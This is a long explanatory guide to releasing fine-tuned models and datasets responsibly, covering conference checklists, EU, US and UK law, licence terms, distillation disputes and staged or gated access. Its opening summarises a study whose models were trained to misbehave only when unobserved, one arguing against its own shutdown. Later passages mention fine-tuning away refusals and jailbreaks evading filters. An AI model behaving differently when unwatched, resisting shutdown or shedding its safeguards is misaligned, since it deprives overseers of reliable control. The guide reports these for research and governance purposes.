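Three recent papers show how differently researchers interpret the NeurIPS safeguards question. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues trained five versions of the open model Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. One version left out warnings about clear dangers, and another argued against its own shutdown. The researchers needed these models to test a method for finding hidden behaviour.

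They answered "N/A", saying that they had not released any high-risk models and never would, and that their datasets were too narrow to pose a high risk. Withholding a model is a safeguard, so "Yes" would have been more accurate. Their supplementary material also contains all the code and data needed to reproduce their results, and because the base model is public, anyone who obtains those files can probably rebuild the withheld models. This poses little risk when a small model merely omits warnings, but it would matter if the model had a dangerous skill.

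In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) studied debates among three copies of a model on multiple-choice questions. The copies abandoned a correct majority answer 253 times in 6,925 debates. The researchers also wrote prompts designed to persuade a model to give a wrong answer, and other people could misuse those prompts.

They answered "Yes" on safeguards and "No" on open access to data and code. They plan to make the evaluation code, summary tables and some of the prompts public, and to restrict access to the riskier prompts and full transcripts, with a separate licence for each tier. This is the most informative of the three answers because a reader can tell which files are restricted and why.

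In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small language models from scratch and released 1,314 checkpoints. They answered "Yes" because their documentation describes acceptable uses of the code, data and models, and gave the same sentence as their answer on broader impacts. Honest users can learn the intended uses from such a list, but it does not stop anyone else. Since the largest of these models had only 169 million weights, "N/A" would have been a reasonable answer.

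Other answers are even less substantial. *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) answers "Yes" and cites only a plan to release the code with licences. *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) answers "No" on the grounds that the project is a research paper rather than a deployed release. That would be a poor reason for a team that published weights, because other people can deploy them.

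The justifications are more useful than the answers, because a reader who counted only the "Yes" answers would credit a team for attaching a licence but miss a team that withheld its models.

### What reviewers can check

Reviewers can check whether a licence exists, whether a gate works and whether the section the authors cite discusses risks. But they have to trust that the authors tested the checkpoint properly, will keep a promise not to release it, and will screen people who ask for restricted files. Reviewers may also miss some things they could check, because the 2026 handbook does not require main-track reviewers to read supplementary material, where Michaelov and colleagues had put their acceptable uses.

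For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the ACL checklists of all 3,214 papers in the main and Findings tracks of EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing that made the forms public. In the main track, 53% of authors did not report discussing any potential risks of their work.

Most of the 53% probably answered "N/A", because Jinnath and Zhao's analysis of justifications includes only 223 "No" answers to the question, out of 1,809 main-track papers. "N/A" may be a fair answer for a paper on a topic like grammar, so Jinnath and Zhao go too far in treating the 53% as authors dismissing the risks. The form alone cannot show how many of these authors overlooked a real risk.

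More worryingly, they found that about 45% of 2,074 justifications for a "No" on any question were empty or no longer than ten words. Word count is a crude measure, since "We release no data or models" is short but sufficient. However, 17.1% of the "No" answers on risks had no justification at all, which is harder to defend. Some authors who answered "Yes" to having discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details.

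*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviews 54 papers published between 2023 and 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems, a field where the risks are much clearer. Of these papers, 57% acknowledged that the agent could help attackers, but only 15% reported a concrete step to prevent or counter that. By contrast, 91% described measures to keep the agent from causing damage during the experiment.

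Release practices in the field were also fairly loose. Researchers published the code for 39% of the papers Happe and Cito reviewed and printed the offensive prompts in another 11%. Only 7% of the papers reported withheld code or restricted access for security reasons. Happe and Cito could only count what the papers reported, so some teams may have taken precautions they did not mention. Most of the papers also predate the stricter rules that security conferences introduced for 2026.

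USENIX Security requires authors to list their mitigations or, if they have none, the risks that remain. For a risky release, this is better than the NeurIPS question, because a team without safeguards has to list the risks instead of just answering "No", and reviewers can judge whether the list is complete.

### Reproducing results without releasing everything

NeurIPS wants authors to control risky models and also to let other researchers reproduce their results, and its rules allow both. Authors who present a new model can give others access to it or explain how to rebuild it, and they may limit access to registered users. They can answer "No" to the question about open data and code unless the code is central to the contribution.

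Explaining how to rebuild a model fine-tuned from a public base can undo the protection gained by withholding it. If the model is dangerous, the team should withhold whatever is hardest to recreate, usually the data.

Restricting data makes errors harder to find. Outsiders can rebuild the headline tables in Li and colleagues' debate study from the public files, but they need the gated transcripts to check every debate. The software that reads the models' answers affects the results. When the researchers removed one of its fallback rules, 55 of 957 debates in the public subset changed category. Someone who could see only the final counts could not discover this.

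A team can also share restricted files only with reviewers. NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep submitted code and data confidential and use them only for the review. A few people can then check for serious errors without the files becoming public. Their review doesn't replace replication, since they have limited time and nobody can repeat their checks later.

### The proposed review board

In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford proposed in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that a review board, rather than the developer alone, should decide who gets access to foundation models, the large general models that others adapt. They worried that a single developer could do serious harm by releasing an unsafe model, and that developers working alone would keep repeating one another's mistakes.

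The process had five steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research on them is most needed.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the access required and a plan for managing the risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal.
4. The board makes a recommendation, and the developer decides whether to approve, reject or defer the request.
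5. If the developer approves, the researcher receives the model or data.

The developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would know about it. Liang and colleagues expected norms to develop gradually from the board's many decisions, each about a particular researcher, purpose and model. They wanted members from universities, industry and civil society, because the public would not trust a board dominated by developers, but one without any might achieve little.

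No one appears to have set up the board. Anthropic's researchers still had no neutral forum to consult when they released their red-teaming conversations later that year. Developers have continued to make these decisions themselves, and conferences review the papers.

The design would not have suited most fine-tuned models anyway. Three reviewers could not review every request for hundreds of thousands of checkpoints, and a board has little power over a model that anyone can recreate from a public base. A board could still be useful for the few research models with a harmful skill that existing open models lack. Researchers who train such models now have to find their own outside advisers, who may be friends or colleagues with the same blind spots.

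### When EU law treats a fine-tuner as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is normally the company that trained the base model. It must document the model, give information to developers who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Systemic risk here means the potential for large-scale harm from the most capable models. In guidelines on how it interprets these rules, the European Commission (2025) generally presumes a change is significant if it uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the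 original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token (a word or piece of a word). For a base model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

One-third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose a team fine-tunes all the weights on 100,000 examples averaging 220 tokens, or 22 million tokens in total. One pass through the data takes

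6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10⁶) ≈ 1 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is more than 200,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, the team would have to train on five trillion tokens.

If the team does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. Even the lower threshold is about 30,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning in the example.

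It is less clear whether a modification below the threshold can ever make someone a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that people who fine-tune become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one-third of the original model's training compute. But CMS calls the threshold indicative, and Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission judges significant changes case by case. A team with an ordinary research checkpoint can reasonably assume that it is not a provider, but a team whose small fine-tune adds a dangerous capability should get legal advice, because the legal test concerns what changed in the model and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

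The amount of compute used is also a poor indicator of a model's safety. Guo and colleagues' experiment with 100 harmless examples showed that fine-tuning can remove most of a checkpoint's refusals while staying far below the compute threshold.

### Open-source and research exemptions

Article 53 of the AI Act exempts providers of some open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for downstream developers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

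To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Releasing a model only to vetted researchers, or under a licence that forbids redistribution, therefore does not seem to qualify. A provider who restricts a model for safety reasons may have more paperwork than one who releases it openly. Most people who fine-tune models are unaffected because they are not providers.

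The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but this exclusion may not cover a public download that companies can use in products. A model counts as placed on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. A university that uploads a checkpoint with no commercial purpose therefore has a good argument that it has not placed the model on the market, while a start-up that uploads one to attract customers has a weaker argument.

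*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. An order to withdraw open weights could stop official distribution in the EU, but it would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

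The EU has also amended the Act, with the Council giving final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the changes delay some duties and simplify others for smaller organisations, but widen the restrictions on AI-generated child abuse images and intimate deepfakes made without consent. Other laws apply whether or not a team is a provider. For instance, EU data protection law applies if the team's dataset contains personal details, however little compute the team used.

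### The US, the UK and China

No general US federal law requires permission to publish model weights. The federal government's 2026 framework for testing models is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty for people who publish weights, even if it covers open models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, unlike the EU test. The total for the 8-billion-weight model in the example would still be only about 1/140 of the threshold.

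In the UK, the rule most likely to affect a small publisher is a criminal offence set out in the Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. It applies regardless of size or compute, and "adapting" can include fine-tuning. Publishers should check the wording and start date in the current statute, because Parliament can amend a bill and new offences often take effect after the Act is passed.

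The offence covers tools made or adapted for this purpose, so it should not apply to a general model that a stranger later misuses. But a team cannot test an image model by trying to produce such images, because making them is already a crime in the UK.

China's new list of export controls on AI technology is still a draft. China cannot use the final version to recall Qwen models that researchers abroad have already downloaded.

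The controls could still delay or prevent the release of future Chinese base models. A team in China that wants to publish a new checkpoint should find out whether the list covers it.

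## Licences and API providers' terms

Few AI laws apply to a team that fine-tunes an existing model, but contracts usually do. Open weights tend to come with a licence, and anyone who uses a model through an API accepts the provider's terms. Some of these licences and terms cover what a team makes with the model, and can limit what the team may publish.

| What the team did | Where the conditions are | What they mainly restrict |
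|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned downloaded weights | The base model's licence | How the team and later recipients may use the new model |
| Trained a model on answers from an API | The provider's terms on outputs | Building models that compete with the provider |
| Fine-tuned a model on the provider's servers | The service agreement and usage policies | The training data, the purpose and who can run the result |
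| Tried to get past a model's safeguards | The usage policies and some licences | The testing itself |

### Stanford Alpaca

Stanford's Alpaca project was subject to both OpenAI's terms and Meta's licence because it used a model from each company. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, wanted an assistant that academics could study, because the best ones were closed. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with examples from 175 human-written instructions and answers, and produced a dataset of 52,000 for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on this dataset in three hours, for less than $100. When the five student authors compared answers without knowing which model had written them, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

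Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for limiting Alpaca to academic research: Meta's licence allowed only non-commercial use of LLaMA, OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures for general use.

In March 2023 Taori and colleagues at Stanford CRFM published the data, training recipe and a demo for their Alpaca model, but not the weights. CRFM said it would release the weights if LLaMA's creators gave permission. Safety was not the main obstacle, as Taori and colleagues argued that publishing the weights too would add little risk because the recipe was so simple.

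The project later published a "weight diff", according to Dasarpai's *Stanford Alpaca*, a blog post that reproduces its documentation. This is a file of the differences Δ between the two models' weights, so a recipient needs LLaMA to rebuild Alpaca:

θ(Alpaca) = θ(LLaMA) + Δ

The method respects the base model's licence as long as people can get the base model only from its owner, but by then they could get LLaMA elsewhere. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests.

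The demo had a content filter and a watermark that helped others recognise Alpaca's text. Taori and colleagues closed the demo because hosting was costly, the filter had shortcomings, and they felt they had mostly achieved their aim of publicising the research. Qi and colleagues later fine-tuned models on the dataset, as did Fraser and colleagues. Withholding the weights kept the project on good terms with Meta but did little to limit misuse, since anyone with a copy of LLaMA could repeat the training for under $100.

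### Terms on outputs and competing models

The large providers still restrict what customers may train on their models' answers. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business and API customers forbids them to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Google's terms for the Gemini API had a similar ban in May 2024, as Henderson and Lemley record, and also barred customers from trying to extract or replicate the underlying models.

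A university account does not avoid the ban, because OpenAI's *Education Terms* also contain it. Anthropic may allow exceptions, since its *K12 Terms*, written for schools, repeat the clause and mention uses that the company has expressly approved. It may be worth asking Anthropic for approval.

OpenAI's agreement does not define "compete". A small model that answers questions about medieval charters hardly competes with ChatGPT, while a general assistant that any company can download might. Most research models fall between these two cases, so researchers have to guess whether theirs compete.

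The agreement has one exception that matters for safety research, which lets customers use outputs to train a model that mainly classifies or organises data, provided they do not distribute it or make it commercially available to others. A team can therefore train a detector of harmful text on OpenAI's outputs and use it privately. If the team publishes the detector's weights, it loses the exception and has to argue that the detector does not compete with anything OpenAI offers. That argument might fail because OpenAI has its own moderation service.

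The terms also depend on the type of account. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover consumer accounts, prohibit both extracting output automatically and presenting output as human-written. The business agreement allows extraction through the means the service provides. Researchers should therefore collect data through the API rather than by running a script on a personal chat account.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

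Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the developers they accused, and much of the evidence is in account records that outsiders cannot inspect.

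These cases differ from ordinary academic work in scale and in the use of false accounts. Sixteen million exchanges is about 300 times the size of the Alpaca dataset. A provider can close a fraudulent account without proving that its ban on competing models is legally valid.

The disputes could still affect academics. A company that cannot get an account with a provider can download a dataset that a university has published, so providers have a reason to care about large public collections of their best models' answers. They are unlikely to worry about a few hundred transcripts in an appendix.

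Henderson and Lemley consider these bans harmful to competition and the least likely of all the terms to be upheld in court. They also see some hypocrisy in the bans, because the companies that impose them argue that they may themselves train on the public's data without permission.

### What the terms mean for published data

Publishing generated data is easier to justify than publishing a model trained on it. OpenAI's agreement gives the customer whatever rights the company has in the output and does not list sharing that output among its restrictions. The customer must still follow OpenAI's usage policies and its separate policy on sharing and publication.

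Most people who download the dataset have not agreed to the API provider's terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that these terms bind only those who deal with the provider, so a third party can train a competing model on outputs it finds online. An OpenAI customer may also be free to train a competing model on another team's published transcripts, because OpenAI's agreement defines output as what the service returns for the customer's own inputs and states that responses generated for other users do not count as the customer's.

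The publisher can attach its own licence to the data, as the Alpaca team did when it limited its data to non-commercial use. But under US law, text written entirely by a model probably has no copyright to license, in which case the licence serves mainly as a statement of what the publisher wants.

Publishers can still help users judge the legal risk for themselves by stating when the data were generated and under which terms.

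OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend the company's protection against third-party copyright claims to customers who distribute output, but not if they have modified the output. A team that cleans its generated dataset before release, as it usually should, may therefore have to face such a claim alone.

### Fine-tuning through an API

A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer keeps control of the process and the result. OpenAI's agreement expressly permits customers to use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's models through its service, but they may not use the service in ways that violate its policies or bypass its safety measures. Training a model to stop refusing plausibly does both, even for research.

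API providers' terms alone have not prevented people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning. Henderson and Lemley cite Qi and colleagues' finding that someone could do this to a version of ChatGPT through the fine-tuning API for less than a dollar. Providers have to add their own checks, such as the safety evaluation OpenAI ran on Fraser and colleagues' model.

Customers also have to make sure they have the right to use their training data. OpenAI's protection against copyright claims does not apply if the customer had no right to use the fine-tuning files. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, which cover fine-tuning of the company's own and other developers' models, customers are responsible for their datasets, and the company accepts no liability for creating the fine-tuned models. If the base model comes from another developer, that model's licence may also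 apply.

OpenAI customers usually cannot publish the fine-tuned weights because they never receive them. Their agreement with OpenAI gives them "only a limited right to use the Services". They own the text the model returns, which does not include the weights. The agreement also prohibits attempts to extract a model. A customer could ask the fine-tuned model thousands of questions and train an open model on the answers, but that might breach the rule on competing models, and the copy would not behave exactly like the original.

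Other researchers can therefore examine such a model only through its owner's account. OpenAI does not allow customers to transfer API keys or share login details, but its agreement does let them build applications for other people to use. A team could set up a small website where reviewers send questions to the model, as long as the team keeps paying for the service and accepts responsibility for what reviewers do there.

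A fine-tuned model hosted by an API provider becomes unavailable when the provider retires the base model, since both run on the same servers. OpenAI's agreement allows the company to change its services at any time. If a change materially reduces what the services can do, the customer's remedy is to end the contract. OpenAI normally deletes the customer's inputs and outputs within 30 days after a contract ends, so a team that relied on OpenAI's copy of its training data could lose the data too.

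Once the provider retires the model, nobody can query it again to check a disputed answer. Other researchers can repeat the fine-tuning on a newer model, but a different result would not show that the first was wrong. For instance, Dubiński and colleagues' educational examples of insecure code affected GPT-4.1 far more than GPT-4o. If GPT-4.1 had been retired before the experiment, the results from GPT-4o would have suggested that the examples had almost no effect.

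A team that works through an API should save the training file, the settings, the exact model name and every answer, including those it did not analyse. It should also repeat the main experiment on an open model if it can. Betley and colleagues did this with a Qwen model, whose weights will remain available even if OpenAI retires its own models.

### Licences that restrict use

Open-source licences let people use software for any purpose. Responsible AI licences keep much of that freedom but add a list of forbidden uses. The best-known family is OpenRAIL, which developers have used for Stable Diffusion and other models. Anyone who shares a modified version of such a model must pass the same restrictions on to its recipients.

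These restrictions can prohibit useful work. Henderson and Lemley quote an OpenRAIL licence that forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". A team that fine-tuned such a model to answer patients' questions would break the licence, however well it tested the model's advice. Henderson and Lemley think such blanket bans may do more harm than good.

Meta attaches an acceptable use policy to its Llama models. The Llama 2 policy forbids uses such as promoting terrorism, harassing people and practising medicine without a licence. The main licence also prohibited using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other language model. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derivative model's name. Its terms for Llama 3.2 prohibit intentionally removing safety measures and contain no exception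 for good-faith research.

A team that removes the refusals from Llama 3.2 to estimate its worst-case risk appears to breach the licence. Someone whose ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weakens the refusals, as often happens, probably doesn't, because the ban covers only intentional removal.

Google's 2024 terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, also require anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the use restrictions. Google claims no rights in Gemma's outputs, but its definition of a derivative includes a model trained on those outputs to perform like Gemma. The conditions can therefore apply to a model that contains none of Gemma's weights. In 2026, Google instead released Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Both Meta and Google have changed their terms between versions, so a team should read the licence for the exact version it uses.

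### How restrictions spread and disappear

Licences with acceptable use policies have not become dominant in the market. Longpre and colleagues classified the licences of the popular models in their sample and weighted them by downloads.

| Type of licence | Share of downloads, 2023 | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open use | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| With an acceptable use policy | 14.5% | 9.7% |
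| None documented | 29.5% | 31.2% |

According to a chart caption in the paper, open-use licences have given way mainly to licences with acceptable use policies. The yearly figures do not support this for the period since 2023, so most of any such shift probably happened earlier. The clearer change is the rise in models with no documented licence, whose share was only 17.3% up to 2022. People who download these models cannot tell from the documentation what they may do with them. The study covers only popular models, and small research checkpoints may well have worse documentation.

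Restrictions also get lost when people pass models on. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to shift from restrictive to permissive as models are derived from one another, often in breach of the parent model's terms. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly upload copies of models with the licence changed or missing. They also found that Stability AI itself ran a web interface where anyone could use a Stable Diffusion model without seeing any terms.

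Some of this drift is probably careless. A researcher who uploads a fine-tuned model has to choose a licence from a list and may pick the usual one for academic code. But a permissive label on a restricted model can mislead a company into building a product on it. Before uploading, a team should trace its model back to the original base and copy any conditions that apply into its own licence and model card.

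### Whether anyone could enforce these terms

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that many of these terms have little legal force in the United States. As of December 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite clear evidence of misuse.

A licence normally works because copying the material without permission would be illegal. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, a person can ignore the licence without infringing anything. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone owns one, because an automated process sets the weights and US copyright requires a human author. They also argue that weights are functional, and copyright does not protect functional things such as procedures or methods. Developers rarely own the training data either. They do own the code that runs the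 model, but other people can easily write a replacement.

The main counter-argument is that US courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that no human could read. Someone who downloads a model copies all of it, whereas many defendants in software cases had copied only a few functional parts. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled software is a translation of code that a person wrote, while no person wrote the weights. The distinction is reasonable, but when they wrote, no court had tested it on a large model.

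A developer could sue for breach of contract instead. That requires an agreement, which Meta gets by making people accept its terms before they download Llama from the official page. Someone who gets a copy elsewhere hasn't agreed to those terms. Federal copyright law may also override a contract that restricts copying of uncopyrightable material. US courts disagree about how far this rule goes, so a clause might be enforceable in Chicago but not in California.

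Anti-hacking laws also give developers little help. In 2021, the US Supreme Court held that people do not commit computer fraud merely by misusing a system they are allowed to access. The US Copyright Office has also said that bypassing a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, does not violate the federal ban on circumventing copyright protection.

Henderson and Lemley concede that narrow rules against specific harms could be enforceable, particularly against someone who clicked to accept them. Their analysis also applies less well outside the United States. OpenAI's agreement places customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK under Irish law, so American rules on copyright and contracts do not apply. Their view that the terms are weak is therefore not a safe reason for a European university to ignore them.

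The likely damages for an honest mistake are small. OpenAI's agreement limits most claims to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, so a team that spent $500 generating data would normally risk about $500. The limit does not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Most disputes go to private arbitration, so even if OpenAI won such a case, the public might learn little about which terms are valid.

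Terms can also affect what people do even if no court enforces them. Companies may comply with a licence of doubtful enforceability to avoid an expensive dispute, and a provider can close an account without suing. For academics, the more immediate pressure may come from conferences such as NeurIPS, whose rules on dataset licences apply even to breaches that no developer would take to court.

The people who take use restrictions seriously are mostly those who were unlikely to cause harm. Someone who fine-tunes a model for fraud already risks prison, so a licence adds little deterrence. Henderson and Lemley therefore want legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly. A publisher can reasonably include use restrictions to tell honest users what the model is unsuitable for, but should not rely on them when deciding whether a dangerous checkpoint is safe to release.

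### Safety testing and the proposed safe harbour

Usage policies can also deter people who look for faults to report. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) warn that users who circumvent its safeguards may lose access, but a red-teaming study has to try to circumvent them. In September 2024, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make a new model reveal its hidden reasoning. The image company Midjourney once warned in its terms that it would "come find You" and collect money from users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money as a result. Researchers were then testing whether image models reproduced copyrighted work, and Midjourney removed the wording after they complained.

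*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. The legal commitment is to protect researchers who test models in good faith and in the public interest, and who report problems according to established practice in computer security. The technical commitment is not to close these researchers' accounts for such work.

The technical commitment would probably matter more. If Henderson and Lemley are right, a lawsuit against a good-faith tester would be hard to win in the United States, but a provider can close an account in minutes. A doctoral student who loses access halfway through a study may have to abandon it, especially if the model is available only from that provider.

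Deciding who counts as a good-faith researcher is the hard part, since a criminal could claim to be one. The proposal's most important condition is that companies should not decide this "at the sole discretion" of their own staff, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed. A company has an interest in finding bad faith when a study embarrasses it. But an outside judge would need to see the tester's requests and act quickly, because a provider cannot leave a real attacker's account open for weeks during a review.

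The safe harbour commitments would protect testing but would not entitle a team to publish any resulting model or dataset. A researcher who strips a model's safeguards under a safe harbour would still have to decide separately whether to release the modified model.

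## Staged, gated and vetted access

A licence sets conditions for people who already have a model. A publisher who wants more control can limit who gets the model, when they get it, or whether they receive the weights at all. The table shows the main ways to do this, which publishers often combine.

| Form | Steps | What it checks | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-staged release | Publish a weaker version or admit a small group, watch what happens, then release more | How people use the early version | Misuse may be hard to see, or may start only with the stronger version |
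| Click-through terms | The user logs in, accepts the terms and downloads the files | That someone with an account clicked "agree" | People can give false details or ignore the terms |
| Manual approval | The user fills in a form, and the publisher accepts or rejects the request | Whether the stated name and purpose seem plausible | Applicants can lie, reviewers are slow, and approved users can pass the files on |
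| Hosted access without weights | The user sends requests to a server, which can filter and log them | Each request and answer | Jailbreaks get past the filters, and someone has to pay for the server |
| Vetted access | The user proves their identity and line of work, and the provider sets their level of access | Identity, employer and account security | Thieves can steal accounts, insiders can be dishonest, and honest applicants may not qualify |

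Vetting works much better for hosted models than for downloads, because a provider can close the account of someone it should not have approved but can't take back a file that person has already downloaded.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of text generators, and published only the smallest, with 124 million weights. It withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion, as well as the training data and code. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. From May, it also shared the larger versions with selected research partners.

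One partner, a team at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the version with 355 million weights, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small increase from the second-largest model to the full one made it more willing to publish the full model. Its reasoning is an early example of an argument from marginal risk.

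Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a hundred came from GPT-2, only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

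By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. Many researchers had thought the caution unwarranted from the start. They accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that academics could not examine the model. Withholding the model did not stop others from replicating it. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own version with 1.5 billion weights, built using about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

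In hindsight, the critics were right about the model. The full GPT-2 is only slightly larger than Llama-3.2-1B, one of the small models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned. But nobody could be sure of this in February 2019, and a nine-month delay was minor compared with a mistake that OpenAI could not have undone. The lack of observed misuse is also weak evidence, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the model after downloading it.

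A better criticism is that OpenAI listed factors it would consider but did not say what finding would make it stop the release. Without such a rule, a staged release tends to end in full release unless something goes badly wrong. Before staging a release, a team should write down what it will measure at each stage and which result would stop the release.

### Staging open weights today

GPT-2 came in four sizes, so OpenAI could release a weak one first. Most research teams have a single checkpoint, so they can only stage who gets it or how recipients use it. Casper and colleagues list beta testing and gated access as ways to watch for unexpected uses before a full release. They also examine several technical options that are still largely experimental.

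In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The user can't run the model without the server, so the developer can still switch it off. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct the server's layers from the data that passes between the two machines. This is easy when the server's part is small, and nobody knows how much harder it gets with larger models.

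Split deployment is also slow, because the two machines have to communicate for every word or piece of a word. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, communication alone adds 25 seconds to an answer of 500 pieces.

Hardware locking ties a model to certified secure chips, so it requires specialised equipment that many developers and users don't have. Developers could also publish an encrypted model that only they can encrypt inputs for, so every user would have to go through them. Current tools for this can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has.

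A developer can also offer fine-tuning through an API before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer would usually leave the training data unrestricted at this stage to see realistic misuse, and that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their data. This seems optimistic, because a criminal who knows the weights are coming can wait for them and avoid being watched.

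For an ordinary research team, the realistic choices are a small group of testers, a hosted demo or a gated download.

### How Hugging Face's gates work

Publishers on Hugging Face can gate a model or dataset from its settings page. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains that users must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the publisher to get access. The publisher can also ask for other details, such as the user's country, company and intended use, and can require users to tick a box accepting conditions. *Gated models* describes the same arrangement for models and suggests using it to share early research models before a wider release.

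Approval is automatic by default, so anyone who shares their details gets the files at once. The gate is essentially a click-through agreement that also records who was given access. Nobody reads the answers first, so a person can get the files with an invented name and purpose.

With manual approval, access requests stay pending until the publisher accepts or rejects them. Publishers can also automate these decisions with their own software. Each approval covers one user rather than an organisation, so every member of a research group has to apply. However, one approved member can still download the files and share them with the rest of the group.

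The publisher can download a report listing each applicant's username, full name and email address, and the time and outcome of each request. The publisher can also withdraw anyone's access at any time, including access granted automatically. This stops further downloads from that page but does not delete copies the user already has.

Collecting email addresses may be the most useful thing an automatic gate does. If the publisher later finds a backdoor in a model or private details in a dataset, it can email the people who downloaded it. Without a gate, it can only post a notice and hope they see it. The publisher will still have no address for anyone who got the files from someone else.

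### Datasets with open and restricted parts

A publisher does not have to put everything behind the same gate. Three well-known datasets handle their riskier content in different ways.

| Dataset | Open to everyone | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | About 838,000 conversations that filters did not flag as toxic | The full collection, for approved applicants |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Nothing | All one million conversations, for users who accept the terms |
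| WMDP | 3,668 test questions and most of the accompanying text | A collection of biology papers, on request |

WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Splitting it by toxicity suits most users, since someone studying how people ask for help with homework doesn't need the toxic chats. But the split does little for privacy. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah and colleagues found that WildChat users revealed personal details even in ordinary tasks such as translation, and a toxicity filter would not catch those details.

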